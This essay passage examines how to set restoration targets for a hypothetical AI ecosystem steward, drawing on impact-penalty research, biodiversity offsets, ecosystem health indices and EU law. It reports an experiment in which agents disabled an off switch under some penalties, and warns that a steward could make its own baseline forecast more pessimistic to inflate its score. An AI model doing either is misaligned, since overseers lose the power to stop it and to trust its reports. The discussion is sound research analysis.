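where Vᵣ(s) is the most reward of kind r that the agent could collect starting from s, and |R| is the number of reward functions. The reward functions need not describe anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that as few as five were enough to steer an agent away from side effects in one of their grid worlds. Their explanation is that abilities overlap. An agent that wrecks a factory's machines becomes worse at almost any task in the factory, including the one its designers really wanted. If this carried over to a steward, people could give it some protection against harms they had forgotten to list.

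Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of the baselines and measures. In addition to the sushi and vase worlds, they used a third in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable. Even the longer route rules out an exact return to the start, because the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box, so the unreachability measure gives both routes the same maximum penalty.

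| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Fails box | Fails box, and also vase if discounted | Fails box |
| Relative reachability | Fails sushi | Fails vase, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | Passes all three |
| Attainable utility | Fails sushi | Fails vase, with a mixed result when counting only losses | Passes all three |

(Unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting state only because its penalty was at the maximum whatever the agent did.)

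These results show each combination at its best, because for each penalty and each world the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored highest on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. The owner of a real steward has no such score. The researchers also gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if the agents did nothing, and they note that nobody can compute relative reachability exactly in anything much bigger than a grid world.

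Another test, which matters a good deal for restoration, let the agent disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalize only losses, including the one version that had passed the other three tests. An agent that stays on can reach more states than one that has been switched off, so these measures counted no loss. Agents left the switch alone under the versions that also penalize gains. Turner and colleagues had argued for penalizing gains for this reason, though the simplest version of their own agent still failed a similar test because it looked only one step ahead.

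But a steward that brings cod back to the bay makes many new conditions possible, and an absolute measure penalizes that gain as much as an equal loss. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains can get in the way of desirable change. Lindner and colleagues argue more generally that impact can be bad, neutral or good, and that a measure of size alone doesn't distinguish between these. They think designers will have to specify which changes are valuable. Designers would then have to do some of the work that the penalty was meant to save them, and perhaps most of it for a steward whose whole task is repair.

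Living systems are also noisy. In a chaotic world any action changes nearly everything later on, so a strict penalty for change stops the agent from acting at all, while a penalty mild enough to let it act may also fail to prevent real damage. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a test around this problem in *SafeLife 1.0*, using a grid that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and patterns spread in ways that are hard to predict. To score an agent, they let the world run without it and sampled 1,000 successive states, then sampled 1,000 more after the agent had acted. They compared the average density of each kind of cell, so that the agent wasn't penalised just because one particular cell differed. They used this method only for scoring, and called the choice of a baseline for training "very much an unsolved problem".

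### When people forecast the counterfactual

Nobody has a perfect model of a forest. Conservationists know from years of running such schemes what happens when a large reward depends on a forecast of what would otherwise have occurred. In a biodiversity offset, a developer pays for conservation work in one place to make up for damage in another, usually with the aim of "no net loss". The work sometimes improves poor habitat, but often it only protects good habitat, and the developer earns credit, called averted loss, for the damage that would have happened there without protection.

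Suppose a developer clears 20 hectares of a 100-hectare woodland and protects the other 80 so well that all 80 are still standing 20 years later. If the authorities assume that unprotected woodland shrinks by 2 per cent a year, they calculate that the 80 hectares would have fallen to 80 × 0.98²⁰, or about 53.4, without protection. They credit the developer with saving 26.6 hectares, which is more than the 20 cleared, so the project shows a gain. If the true rate is 0.2 per cent, protection saved only about 3.1 hectares.

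| Yearly loss without protection | What would remain of the 80 ha | Averted loss | Net result after clearing 20 ha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 76.9 ha | 3.1 ha | −16.9 ha |
| 2% | 53.4 ha | 26.6 ha | +6.6 ha |
| 4.2% | 33.9 ha | 46.1 ha | +26.1 ha |

The same trees are standing in every row, but the project breaks even at an assumed loss of about 1.4 per cent a year, and the developer can report a gain at any higher rate. To make up for 20 cleared hectares, the developer must protect about 60 hectares at an assumed loss of 2 per cent a year, but about 510 at 0.2 per cent.

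The 4.2 per cent is the highest annual rate of decline that *Locking in loss* (Maron, Bull and colleagues, 2015) found implied by the credits in Australian offset policies. On average, the implied rates were more than five times steeper than recent losses of vegetation. Every jurisdiction allowed credit for averted loss, but few stated what decline they assumed. Some of the assumed decline could be in the vegetation's condition, as when weeds invade it, which a count of hectares would miss. But condition would have to be falling fast to explain the gap, and the policies that dealt with condition separately did not assume that it was.

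Even a consistent method can turn a mistaken forecast into fact. Suppose the authorities apply the 2 per cent rate to the cleared land as well. They would then forecast that the 20 hectares would have shrunk to 13.4 anyway, so the developer owes only 13.4 and can meet that by protecting 40.2. Of the 60.2 hectares in the deal, 40.2 survive, or 67 per cent, the same share that would have been left after 20 years of decline at 2 per cent a year. If the true rate was 0.2 per cent, 96 per cent would have survived without the deal. Pannell Discussions' *Environmental offsets 5* (2025) states that "whatever is assumed will become the reality". South Australia requires offsets to exceed the damage by 10 per cent, which helps, but not nearly enough to correct a tenfold error in the forecast.

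Bull and colleagues showed how much the assessment of an offset scheme depends on what it is compared with. They modelled a region over 100 years, generously assuming that each offset immediately creates as much biodiversity as the matching development destroys. They varied the background trend and compared the outcome with three alternatives.

| Trend without people's intervention | Compared with the starting level | Compared with no development | Compared with development and no offsets |
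|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | Net loss | Net gain | Net gain |
| Stable | No net loss | No net loss | Net gain |
| Improving | Net gain | Net loss | Net gain |

The last column contains only gains, so a developer who is allowed to choose that comparison can't fail. The top row is the common situation in conservation, and there the choice of comparison determines whether the scheme counts as a loss or a gain. Many policies don't specify which comparison to use.

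They then ran a more realistic model of the grasslands west of Melbourne, where offsets take time to mature. Across the whole landscape, development with offsets produced a net loss compared with the starting level, although after about 30 years it did better than no development, because unmanaged grassland was deteriorating anyway. When they counted only the developed sites and the offset sites, they found a net gain from about year 20, because this left out the decline in the grassland between those sites. An AI steward that reports only on the plots it manages could make the same mistake.

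Observed outcomes support averted loss less than models do. *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation* (2023) examined offsets in the Australian state of Victoria between 2008 and 2018, most of them on land that already had nearly complete tree cover. The study used two methods to estimate what would have happened without the scheme, and neither showed any effect from the offsets that protected standing vegetation. Most of the increase in woody cover would also have happened anyway. The data weren't good enough to determine whether the whole policy achieved its goal of a net gain, but a gain looks unlikely.

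Australia has since rewritten its national rules without settling the question. An official review had found that many offsets gave weak protection to habitat that may never have been in danger, according to MinterEllison's *EPBC Act Reforms*. A new offsets standard took effect on 21 August 2026. It requires developers to show a "measurable improvement" over the baseline of the offset site and a "net gain" over the baseline of the damaged site (Shea, Rafie and colleagues, *New National Environmental Standards for Offsets, Community Engagement and Data*, 2026). But EDO's *First four EPBC Standards have been made* (2026) points out that "net gain" still has no meaningful definition, so the decision-maker can interpret it freely.

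Wintle, Maron and colleagues (2026), in *Submission to the National Environmental Standard for Environmental Offsets*, had warned that "net gain" has two meanings. An absolute net gain is measured against the condition on a fixed date, while a relative one is measured against a forecast decline. At the 2 per cent rate, the woodland project makes a relative gain of 6.6 hectares and an absolute loss of 20 hectares. The Biodiversity Council's *Submission to the National Environmental Standard for Environmental Offsets* (2026) later asked the government to fix the baseline at the condition on the day of approval.

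Measuring against a fixed date would remove the reward for exaggerating the decline, but developers in a declining region would have to make up for losses they did not cause. Bull and colleagues describe this as a choice about who pays. When biodiversity is falling, a fixed baseline makes the land manager pay to maintain it, while everyone else benefits. That may well be good policy, but it doesn't measure the developer's own effect.

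The same conflict of interest could arise inside an AI steward. If one system both forecasts what would have happened without it and is rewarded for beating that forecast, training can raise its score by making the forecast more pessimistic, with no benefit to the forest. Somebody else should make the forecast, and the owners should check it against land that the steward leaves alone. The Hilo team left four of its plots uncleared, which let it observe what happened without the work. The drawback is that the steward can't help the plants in untreated plots. Such plots also work badly for a single bay or a species with one population, where there is nothing similar to leave alone.

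### Doing nothing is not neutral

Untreated plots show what happens when nobody acts, and many valued places exist only because people manage them. A farmer cuts a traditional hay meadow once a year, after most of the flowers have set seed, and carries the hay away. This keeps the soil poor and stops a few tall grasses from taking over. If the mowing stops, dead grass builds up, the tall grasses crowd out the flowers, and shrubs and then trees usually follow. People also kept heaths open by grazing, cutting or burning the heather, and where they stop, trees such as birch and pine tend to move in. Bull and colleagues report that the native grasslands of Victoria would keep losing value even without further human activity, partly because of invasive species, so protecting them from builders isn't enough.

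Lindner and colleagues similarly concluded that doing nothing is a safe default for a cleaning robot, but not for an agent whose task needs continuous control. A self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. This makes the stepwise baseline especially troublesome, because at every moment the agent compares its action with doing nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley feared that such an agent might conclude that doing nothing was the least disruptive option.

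Krakovna and colleagues noticed a subtler fault. If an agent driving on a winding road stops acting at any point, the car will crash and spill the passenger's coffee. An agent that drives safely but spills the coffee therefore incurs no penalty, since the coffee is spilled in the baseline too. Similarly, a steward that drove a heavy machine over the orchids in a hay meadow would incur little penalty, because the orchids disappear from the baseline once the simulated mowing stops.

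It also matters whether the baseline is a world in which the steward does nothing or one in which it was never installed. Lindner and colleagues note that Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, in an early proposal for low-impact AI, used a world where people had never switched the system on. If a car's driving system does nothing, the car may crash, whereas without the system a person would have kept driving. Similarly, once a farmer has handed over the mowing of a meadow and sold the mower, a steward that does nothing will lose the meadow. That loss doesn't count as an effect if the baseline is the steward's own inaction, but it does if the baseline is a world without the steward, where the farmer would have kept mowing.

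Lindner and colleagues consider replacing the baseline of doing nothing with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road. They warn that writing such a policy takes time and isn't always possible, and they regard the general problem as open. Writing one for a meadow is fairly easy, because farmers know when to cut, when to remove the hay and when to let the cattle in. The owners could tell the steward to compare each plan with another year of that routine.

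They would then also have settled part of the target. If mowing is the default, a steward that lets trees grow is changing the meadow and has to justify it. An ecologist who wanted woodland would start from the opposite default and ask the steward to justify each cut. A language-model steward might have no β or d in its instructions, only a sentence telling it to avoid unnecessary changes, but it would still have to treat either mowing or letting trees grow as the change.

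## Can a system's health be defined without its past?

Every comparison so far has measured a system against something else, such as its own past, a less damaged site, or a forecast of what would have happened anyway. A doctor seems to need no such comparison, since she can examine a stranger and find him healthy without asking what he was like ten years ago. If ecologists could judge a forest's health in the same way, its owners could tell an AI steward to keep it healthy without arguing over which past date to use as the target.

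### Vigour, organisation and resilience

The ecological economist Robert Costanza made the best-known attempt, in *Toward an Operational Definition of Ecosystem Health* (1992). He called an ecosystem healthy if it is active, keeps its organisation over time and recovers from stress. His index multiplies three quantities:

HI = V × O × R

V is vigour, the system's activity, which an ecologist might measure as the plant material that grows in a year. O is organisation, which rises with the variety of species and the connections between them, such as who eats whom. R is resilience, which Costanza and Michael Mageau suggested estimating, in *What Is a Healthy Ecosystem?* (1999), as the largest stress a system can recover from divided by its recovery time. Organisation and resilience run from 0 to 1. The index multiplies the three values, so a system with no resilience scores zero, however fast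 it grows.

The formula contains no date, but it still requires a comparison. Vigour has no natural scale, and a healthy desert produces less growth in a year than a badly polluted marsh. The desert's vigour can be judged only against that of a similar desert that people already consider healthy. Organisation and resilience are also relative measures, so someone has to decide what counts as a score of 1.

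### Scoring a stream

The biologist James Karr started from the problem that American regulators were legally required to restore the biological integrity of the nation's waters but mostly tested for chemicals. In *Assessing Biological Integrity in Running Waters*, Karr, Fausch and colleagues (1986) cited a national survey of degraded streams. Chemical problems had reduced the potential for fish in 56 per cent of the stretches, but damaged habitat had done so in 50 per cent and altered flow in 67 per cent. The fish living in a stream will show the effects of a straightened channel, which a water sample would miss.

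*Assessment of Biotic Integrity Using Fish Communities* (Karr, 1981) proposed judging a stream's health by its fish. A biologist nets about 100 metres of a small stream, identifies and counts all but the tiniest young fish, and rates the catch on twelve measures. Under the scoring in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *An Introduction to the Index of Biotic Integrity*, a measure earns five points if it is close to what a stream with little human influence would give, one if it is far off, and three if it is in between.

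Here is an invented headwater stream in Illinois. The expected number of species and the limits for green sunfish and omnivores come from Karr, and the other expected values are illustrative.

| Measure | In the catch | Expected with little human influence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish species | 7 | 10 to 15 | 3 |
| Species that tolerate little disturbance | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Darter species (small, bottom-living fish) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
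| Sucker species | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sunfish species, leaving out green sunfish | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Share of green sunfish, which do well in damaged streams | 24% | Low; over 20% is a bad sign | 1 |
| Share of hybrids | 1% | None | 3 |
| Number of fish | 200 | About 200 | 5 |
| Share of omnivores | 48% | Under 20%; over 45% is very bad | 1 |
| Share of insect-eating minnows | 12% | About half | 1 |
| Share of top predators, such as bass | None | A few per cent | 1 |
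| Share with disease or deformities | 1% | Very low | 5 |

The total is 30 on a scale from 12 to 60, which puts the stream in Karr's "poor" class. That fits his description of such streams, in which omnivores and hardy species dominate and top predators are scarce.

The score depends mostly on the third column, which biologists fill in from reference sites, in this case streams of similar size in the same region. Suppose the county has no undamaged streams left. After a century of farming, its best one holds eight species, including one darter, one sucker and one sunfish other than the green sunfish, and no sensitive species. If the biologist uses that stream as the standard, the stream being scored earns five points on each of the first five measures. Its total rises to 42 and its rating becomes "fair", although its fish haven't changed.

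Karr called defining the baseline "a key problem" and warned that in many regions of North America it was difficult or impossible to find a site with an excellent fish community. The index takes its baseline from a present-day site rather than a past date, but the site is useful only because it still resembles the past.

Karr drew the fixed percentages from his experience of midwestern streams, so they are less independent than they look. Biologists elsewhere have changed the measures, and *Example IBI*, by Rokosch, Book and Fennessy, reproduces a list of variants. Some versions count only native species, and one leaves out *Salmo*, the genus that includes the European brown trout. Introduced trout would raise a stream's score under the original count but not under these versions. Someone therefore has to decide whether trout are a sign of health before sampling begins.

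### Is health only a metaphor?

Glenn Suter, an environmental toxicologist, attacked the whole approach in *A Critique of Ecosystem Health Concepts and Indexes* (1993). He argued that ecosystems are not organisms, so they are healthy only in a metaphorical sense, and that attempts to measure this health combine unlike things into a number with no meaning of its own. In his view, nobody can predict the number or tell from it what went wrong, and good results on some measures hide a bad result on another. If a third of the fish in a stream with a perfect score of 60 developed tumours, and nothing else changed, the score would fall only to 56. Suter wanted scientists to report each of the ecosystem's actual responses separately.

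Karr and colleagues partly answered this by keeping the twelve ratings in the index as well as the total, so a biologist who sees a low score can look up which ratings fell. This preserves the information that the total loses, but it also suggests that a manager needs the ratings rather than the total. A steward rewarded for the total would have no reason to look at the ratings.

In *The Value of Ecosystem Health* (1995), the philosopher J. Baird Callicott replied to the charge that ecosystem health is only a metaphor. He agreed that ecosystems are not superorganisms, but argued that their health is the normal occurrence of ecological processes, which he considered objective despite some room for social judgement. Deciding what is normal again requires a standard, as it does in medicine. A doctor can interpret a blood test without knowing the patient's past because she can compare it with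 a range taken from a large number of healthy people. An ecologist may have only three similar streams to compare, all of them farmed. Patients can also say that they feel ill, and they die, whereas a damaged ecosystem usually turns into a different one.

Resilience causes a separate problem. Karr and colleagues wrote that streams with integrity withstand or quickly recover from most disturbances, while degraded ones are likely to slide into something worse. That may often be true of streams, but it isn't true of ecosystems in general. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues pointed out in *From Metaphor to Measurement* (2001) that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can both be highly resilient. Some lakes stay murky long after the pollution that clouded them has stopped. Invented figures show what this does to Costanza's index:

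| Lake | V | O | R | HI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 48 |
| Murky and easy to disturb | 200 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Murky and hard to shift | 200 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 56 |

Farm fertiliser makes the algae grow, so vigour doubles while organisation halves. The index correctly ranks the first murky lake below the clear one. But the lake that is hardest to repair comes out healthiest of all. (Karr and colleagues would distrust its vigour as well, since they warn that a large harvest can be a sign of lost integrity.)

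A defender can reply that only the resilience of a good state should count. Carpenter's group made a similar demand in their subtitle, "Resilience of What to What?" The rule is sensible, but a manager can't apply it without first knowing which state is good, and the index was supposed to be the way to determine that.

### Does an ecosystem have a good of its own?

Studying the forest itself may be another way to settle the target. A dog has a good of its own, which people discover by studying dogs rather than by voting. If the same were true of a forest, ecologists could discover the right target, and the four managers in Colorado could in principle learn which of them was right.

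Aldo Leopold, an American forester and wildlife ecologist, wrote as if a system's health could be defined without its past. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), he held that an action is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", meaning the soil, water, plants and animals together. He described the health of land as its capacity to renew itself. But he also thought that a science of land health needed "a base datum of normality", so he looked for reference sites in wilderness, and in north-eastern Europe, where he believed people had farmed for centuries without ruining the soil.

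Callicott turned these remarks into a theory in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980). He made the good of the biotic community the ultimate measure of right and wrong and valued individual animals largely for what they contribute to it, which is clearly dangerous for those animals.

Harley Cahen argued in *Against the Moral Considerability of Ecosystems* (1988) that ecosystems have no good of their own to promote. He accepted that a thing without feelings can have interests, provided it has goals. A tree experiences nothing, but its roots grow towards water, so it makes sense to call a drought bad for the tree. Ecosystems can also appear to have goals, as when a burnt forest grows back with much the same mix of species.

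Cahen objected that a system can tend towards a state without having that state as a goal. People who take the shortest way across a lawn, for example, wear a track in the grass, and if a gardener reseeds it, the track comes back. Nobody was aiming to make a track, and it would be odd to say that the gardener had harmed the track. Cahen thought the stability of ecosystems was a similar by-product of individual plants and animals growing, feeding and breeding. For stability to be a forest's goal, it would have to help explain why the forest behaves as it does. Natural selection could provide that explanation if it favoured stable ecosystems over unstable ones, but biologists have little evidence that it works on whole ecosystems, which don't have offspring in any ordinary sense.

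In *Artificial Ecosystem Selection* (2000), William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias tested whether selection can act on whole ecosystems. They grew small cress-like plants in pots and started each new set with soil from the pots with the heaviest plants. In a second line, they used soil from the pots with the lightest plants. The two lines diverged over repeated rounds, so whole communities of soil microbes can respond to selection. But the researchers did the selecting, and nobody selects soil from wild forests to start new ones, so the result weakens Cahen's premise without overturning it.

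Other defenders reject his account of goals. Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani argued in *Function in Ecology* (2014) that a part of an ecosystem has a function if it helps to maintain the system that in turn maintains the part. For example, plants hold soil in place, and the soil supports the plants. This definition does not depend on the history of selection, whereas on Cahen's view even an organism's good depends on the past, because eyes are for seeing only if sight helped the organism's ancestors to survive. But an invaded forest can maintain itself as well as a native one, so defining function by self-maintenance again allows a resilient degraded state to count as healthy.

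In *Ecosystem Health* (2004), Katie McShane defended the claim that ecosystems can literally be healthy. She conceded that what is good for an ecosystem depends on how people define it, and that their interests affect the definition. But she argued that an ecosystem can still have a good of its own, since people's interests also affect what they count as a person. In *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited* (2014), she added that biology has blurred the line Cahen relied on, because a human body is itself a community, full of microbes it needs.

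McShane's reply that ecosystems have a good seems right, but a steward must also choose how to define the ecosystem before it can protect that good. At Hilo, the introduced trees are destroying the system if it is defined as "the native wet forest", but they may be sustaining it if it is defined as "the forest on this slope". Each definition gives the steward a real good to protect.

### How a law settles it

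The European Union needed a definition that it could enforce against 27 governments. Its *Regulation (EU) 2024/1991 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Nature Restoration Regulation, says a habitat is in "good condition" when its structure, functions and typical species reflect "the high level of ecological integrity, stability and resilience" that it needs to last. Of Leopold's three terms, this definition keeps integrity and stability but replaces beauty with resilience.

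The definition mentions no past date, and it avoids the problem of the healthy murky lake because it applies to listed habitat types. For land and fresh water, the list comes from a 1992 directive covering habitats in Europe that were disappearing, rare or especially typical of a region, including heaths, bogs and hay meadows. A heath that has turned into birch wood may be very resilient, but it is not a heath in good condition. According to the Regulation's preamble, restorers may even have to remove forest to bring back mowing or grazing. The list therefore serves as a baseline. Officials and scientists chose existing European habitats that they didn't want to lose, rather than deriving the list from integrity or resilience.

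A second definition deals with quantity. The "favourable reference area" is the minimum area that a habitat type needs in a country, within each natural region, to remain viable in the long term with its typical species. It consists of the area that exists now, plus whatever more is necessary. Governments must put restoration measures in place on a rising share of the land that falls short:

| Deadline | Share of area in poor condition | Share of extra area needed |
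|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 30% |
| 2040 | 60% | 60% |
| 2050 | 90% | 100% |

They can lower some of these figures if they justify it, for example to 80 per cent by 2050 for very common habitats. They must have measures in place by each date, but recovery may take decades longer.

Article 14 requires governments to take account of "records of historical distribution" and projected changes in climate when they set a favourable reference area. This is close to the restoration standards' reference model. It leaves much to judgement, because two competent ecologists could derive different minimum areas from the same old maps and climate projections.

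Under the same article, a government that knows less about its land can have a smaller 2030 target, because it counts only areas whose condition it knows. Suppose a country has 10,000 square kilometres of listed habitats and has surveyed 6,000, half of them in poor condition. It must put measures in place on 30 per cent of 3,000, or 900 square kilometres. If the unsurveyed land is in the same state, a full survey would have raised this to 1,500. The gap should close later, since governments must know the condition of 90 per cent of the habitat area by 2030 and all of it by 2040.

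The European Union put off deciding how much is enough for some other features, such as pollinators, woodland birds and city trees. Governments have until 2030 to set "satisfactory levels" through an open process based on the latest science. Meanwhile, they must show a rising trend in a forest bird index and in six of seven other forest indicators, which include deadwood, carbon and the share of forest dominated by native trees. The first trend is measured from the forest's state on 18 August 2024, when the Regulation took effect. This is a practical compromise, because people who disagree about how much deadwood a forest should have can often agree that it has too little.

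The Regulation also excuses "unavoidable habitat transformations" that climate change directly causes. This exemption applies to the duty to stop good areas from deteriorating, and a similar one applies to the forest indicators. The percentage targets for restoration still stand. To use the exemption for a dried-out bog, for example, a government has to show that climate change dried it out and that this would have happened whatever anyone did about the drains. That is a counterfactual claim, and governments have the same temptation to exaggerate it as developers have when they forecast decline.

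Shen and Normand, in *Nature restoration legislation means redefining targets and forecasting progress*, want to go further and replace reference states with targets based on ecosystem functions that can survive future conditions. They cite a review in which more than 90 per cent of restoration efforts were judged against present-day sites, and another that found restored sites rarely match their references. But they keep history as a guide to which functions are natural in a place, and they acknowledge that the law requires restoring listed habitats. A function such as storing carbon or slowing floods could justify a spruce plantation, which history and the habitat list both help to rule out.

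Draft national plans were due on 1 September 2026. Each draft will receive public comments, and governments will have a year to finish, according to the European Commission's *EU countries submit draft plans on restoring nature* (2026). Spain's plan covers 9,475 square kilometres of habitats and about 200 species before 2030, according to *España pone fecha a reparar su naturaleza* (2026). B.T.'s *Regeringen sender forsinket plan for naturgenopretning til EU* (2026) reported that Denmark sent its draft, its first restoration plan of any kind, on 1 December, three months late.

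Ireland met the deadline and published its draft on 24 November. The Irish Times' *Nature restoration plan seeks to reverse biodiversity decline in the State* (2026) reported that 300 kilometres of blocked or diverted rivers will return to their "original course" by 2050. The Regulation defines a free-flowing river as one with no artificial barriers and largely unaffected natural functions, without reference to where the river used to run, so Ireland has gone beyond that definition if the newspaper's phrase is accurate. *Ireland's nature plan hopes to boost climate resilience and bring economic benefits* (Ní Aodha, 2026) reported that the draft puts the cost of restoration at €5.8 billion by 2050. The minister responsible could not yet say where the money would come from, according to the National Parks and Wildlife Service's *Minister O'Sullivan publishes Ireland's draft Nature Restoration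 Plan* (2026).

### Defining flourishing for AI

Some AI researchers have begun to ask a similar question about people. Most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, aims to prevent harm. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, May 2026) compares this focus to a psychology that studied only mental illness. The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, wants AI systems that stay safe and also actively support "human and ecological flourishing", in ways that vary between communities and that users help to define.

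Proponents of positive alignment describe an AI's behaviour as a landscape with basins, called attractors, where it tends to settle. Existing safety work raises hills around the bad basins, such as flattery and manipulation, but leaves a wide area in which the system is merely "not-unsafe". Positive alignment would add good basins, so that the system settles into behaviour that helps people and avoids harm along the way.

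This picture has the same weakness as Costanza's resilience. Flattery is also a basin, possibly a deep one, so stable behaviour isn't necessarily good. Someone first has to decide which basins are good. To address this, Laukkonen and colleagues review four families of theory, which identify a good life with happiness, with getting what one wants, with a list of goods such as friendship and achievement, or with the exercise of virtues. They decline to choose one, and admit that flourishing is "currently poorly-defined" and that nobody can judge it with "a view from nowhere".

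They do suggest starting from values that recur across many cultures, such as safety, relationships and the ability to make one's own choices. This resembles building a reference model from several sites, and it shares the risk that all of them have lost the same thing. They also agree with Suter, in effect, that no single number is enough, arguing that flourishing "cannot be collapsed into a single reward signal". Yet they call for research to turn it into metrics that machines can use. Candidates include whether a person can later do alone a task that an AI helped with, and whether the person's sense of autonomy and competence has grown. These are good measures for a student. But they compare people with their earlier selves, so an eighty-year-old with failing eyesight may score lower on all of them and still be flourishing.

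The proposal avoids one difficulty because people can speak for themselves. Cahen's argument doesn't apply to someone who has goals and can state them, and a user can tell an AI that its idea of a good life is wrong. For decisions about one person's own life, that may remove most of the need for a reference state. Some need remains because people's preferences shift and often conflict with their long-term interests, as Laukkonen and colleagues stress. They leave open when an AI may resist a user's request.

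The proposal by Laukkonen and colleagues helps much less with anything people share. It would let communities customise their own versions of an AI and leave any they dislike, but neighbours who use different chatbots still share a river that can follow only one course. For nonhuman life, the proposal points to frameworks for assessing animals' physical and mental wellbeing, but a forest has no mental wellbeing to assess. An AI steward built on these principles would probably consult the people along the river and be open about its uncertainty, but someone would still have to tell it what kind of river to aim for.

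## When is restoration no longer possible, and what should replace it?

People can agree on a restoration target and still be unable to reach it. The residents of a valley may want their river returned to its old course, for example, and then find that a housing estate has been built there. Ecologists have argued for twenty years about how managers can tell that a target is out of reach and what they should aim for instead.

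### Historical, hybrid and novel ecosystems

*Novel ecosystems* (Hobbs, Arico and colleagues, 2006) drew attention to places with a mix of species that had never occurred before in that kind of environment. People had caused the change, deliberately or not, but the new mix persisted without their help. Most such places were either abandoned farmland or wild land that people had damaged. One example was the dry grassland of New Zealand's South Island. Forest covered nearly all of the country below the treeline until about 1200, when Polynesian settlers began burning large areas of it. Grass replaced the burned forest, Europeans later introduced sheep, and conservationists now work to preserve the grassland.

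The group described two kinds of threshold that could keep the old ecosystem from returning. A biotic threshold involves living things, for example when the original plants cannot reach the site or invasive species crowd out their seedlings. An abiotic threshold involves physical conditions, such as soil that has washed away or turned salty. Where the old ecosystem was very unlikely to return, the group thought that trying to restore it might be a "hopeless quest" and that the money would do more good in less damaged places. One reviewer of the draft objected that the examples were ecological disasters.

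In 2009, Hobbs, Higgs and Harris added a middle category. They illustrated the scheme with eucalypt woodland in south-western Australia.

| Category | Definition in 2009 | Woodland example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | Within the range of variation of the past | Woodland with little alteration |
| Hybrid | Keeps some historical characteristics, but its species or functions are outside that range | Woodland with introduced weeds, which people may be able to control while native plants regrow |
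| Novel | Species, functions or both are completely transformed | Land where rising salt has changed the soil and the movement of water |

Old farm fields are near the point where restoration is no longer possible. They hold extra phosphorus from fertiliser, few native seeds reach them, and weeds take hold first. Restoring the woodland there would take intense effort, and the weeds would probably come back.

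The three admitted that the line between hybrid and novel ecosystems was "somewhat arbitrary", and they used two different tests for it. They called an ecosystem novel if nearly all its species were new to the area, but also suggested calling it hybrid if most of its species had changed while its water, nutrients and other measurable traits had not. A Hawaiian forest of introduced trees that still cycles nutrients normally is novel by the first test and hybrid by the second.

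A 2013 book edited by Hobbs, Higgs and Carol Hall again changed the distinction between hybrid and novel ecosystems. Hobbs, Higgs and colleagues (2014) quote its working definition in *Managing the whole landscape*, which separates the two by "practical limitations" on recovery, whether ecological, environmental or social. They add that almost any change short of a drastic physical one may be reversible in theory. In Florida's Everglades, for example, restorers stripped the soil from abandoned farmland that years of ploughing, fertiliser and invasive plants had altered. But limits on money, technology and institutions often make a change irreversible in practice, at least for now. Under this definition, whether an altered ecosystem counts as hybrid or novel could therefore depend on how rich the country is.

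### Why a lake may stay murky

Shallow lakes are the clearest example of a threshold. Phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds algae, which cloud the water. A clear lake can absorb a lot of phosphorus with little visible change, because underwater plants hold down the mud and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. Past some point, the water becomes too dark for the plants. Once the plants are gone, fish stir up the mud and eat the tiny animals, and the lake stays murky.

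Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, give a minimal model of this behaviour. With its constants set to simple values, it is

dx/dt = a − x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

where x is the phosphorus in the water and a is the rate at which more flows in. The term −x is the loss of phosphorus, which rises with the amount present. The last term is recycling from the mud. It is close to zero while x is well below 1, and climbs steeply towards 1 as x passes that level. The lake settles where gains and losses balance, so that dx/dt = 0.

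Suppose the inflow rises slowly from 0.3 to 0.7 and people then reduce it again. The lake settles at these levels of phosphorus:

| Inflow, a | While the inflow is rising | While the inflow is falling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| 0.70 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

When the inflow a rises above about 0.66, the clear state disappears and the lake jumps to the murky one. Lowering the inflow to 0.6 or 0.5, where the lake used to be clear, then has very little effect. The lake shows hysteresis, clearing only when a falls below about 0.39, roughly 40 per cent less than the level that caused the collapse.

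There may be an easier way to restore the lake than cutting inflow further. With a at 0.5, the balance also holds at x = 1, but it is unstable there. A lake just below that level drifts to the clear state, and one just above it drifts to the murky state. If managers could push x from 1.45 to below 1, even briefly, the lake would then move to the clear state on its own. Scheffer and colleagues report that in real lakes, temporarily removing much of the fish stock has restored clear water permanently, provided that nutrient levels were not too high.

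The model can also produce a lake that no cut in inflow will clear. If the last term, which represents recycling from the mud, is multiplied by more than 1.46, the recovery threshold falls below zero, and inflow can't be negative. Managers could still treat or remove the mud, so "irreversible" here means irreversible by cutting inflow alone. Replacing the exponent 8 with 2 removes the second state, and the lake then responds smoothly as inflow rises or falls. *Network resilience* (2020) notes that the higher the exponent, the wider the gap between collapse and recovery. To find out whether a particular lake has a threshold, an ecologist has to estimate such numbers from data, usually before the lake has collapsed.

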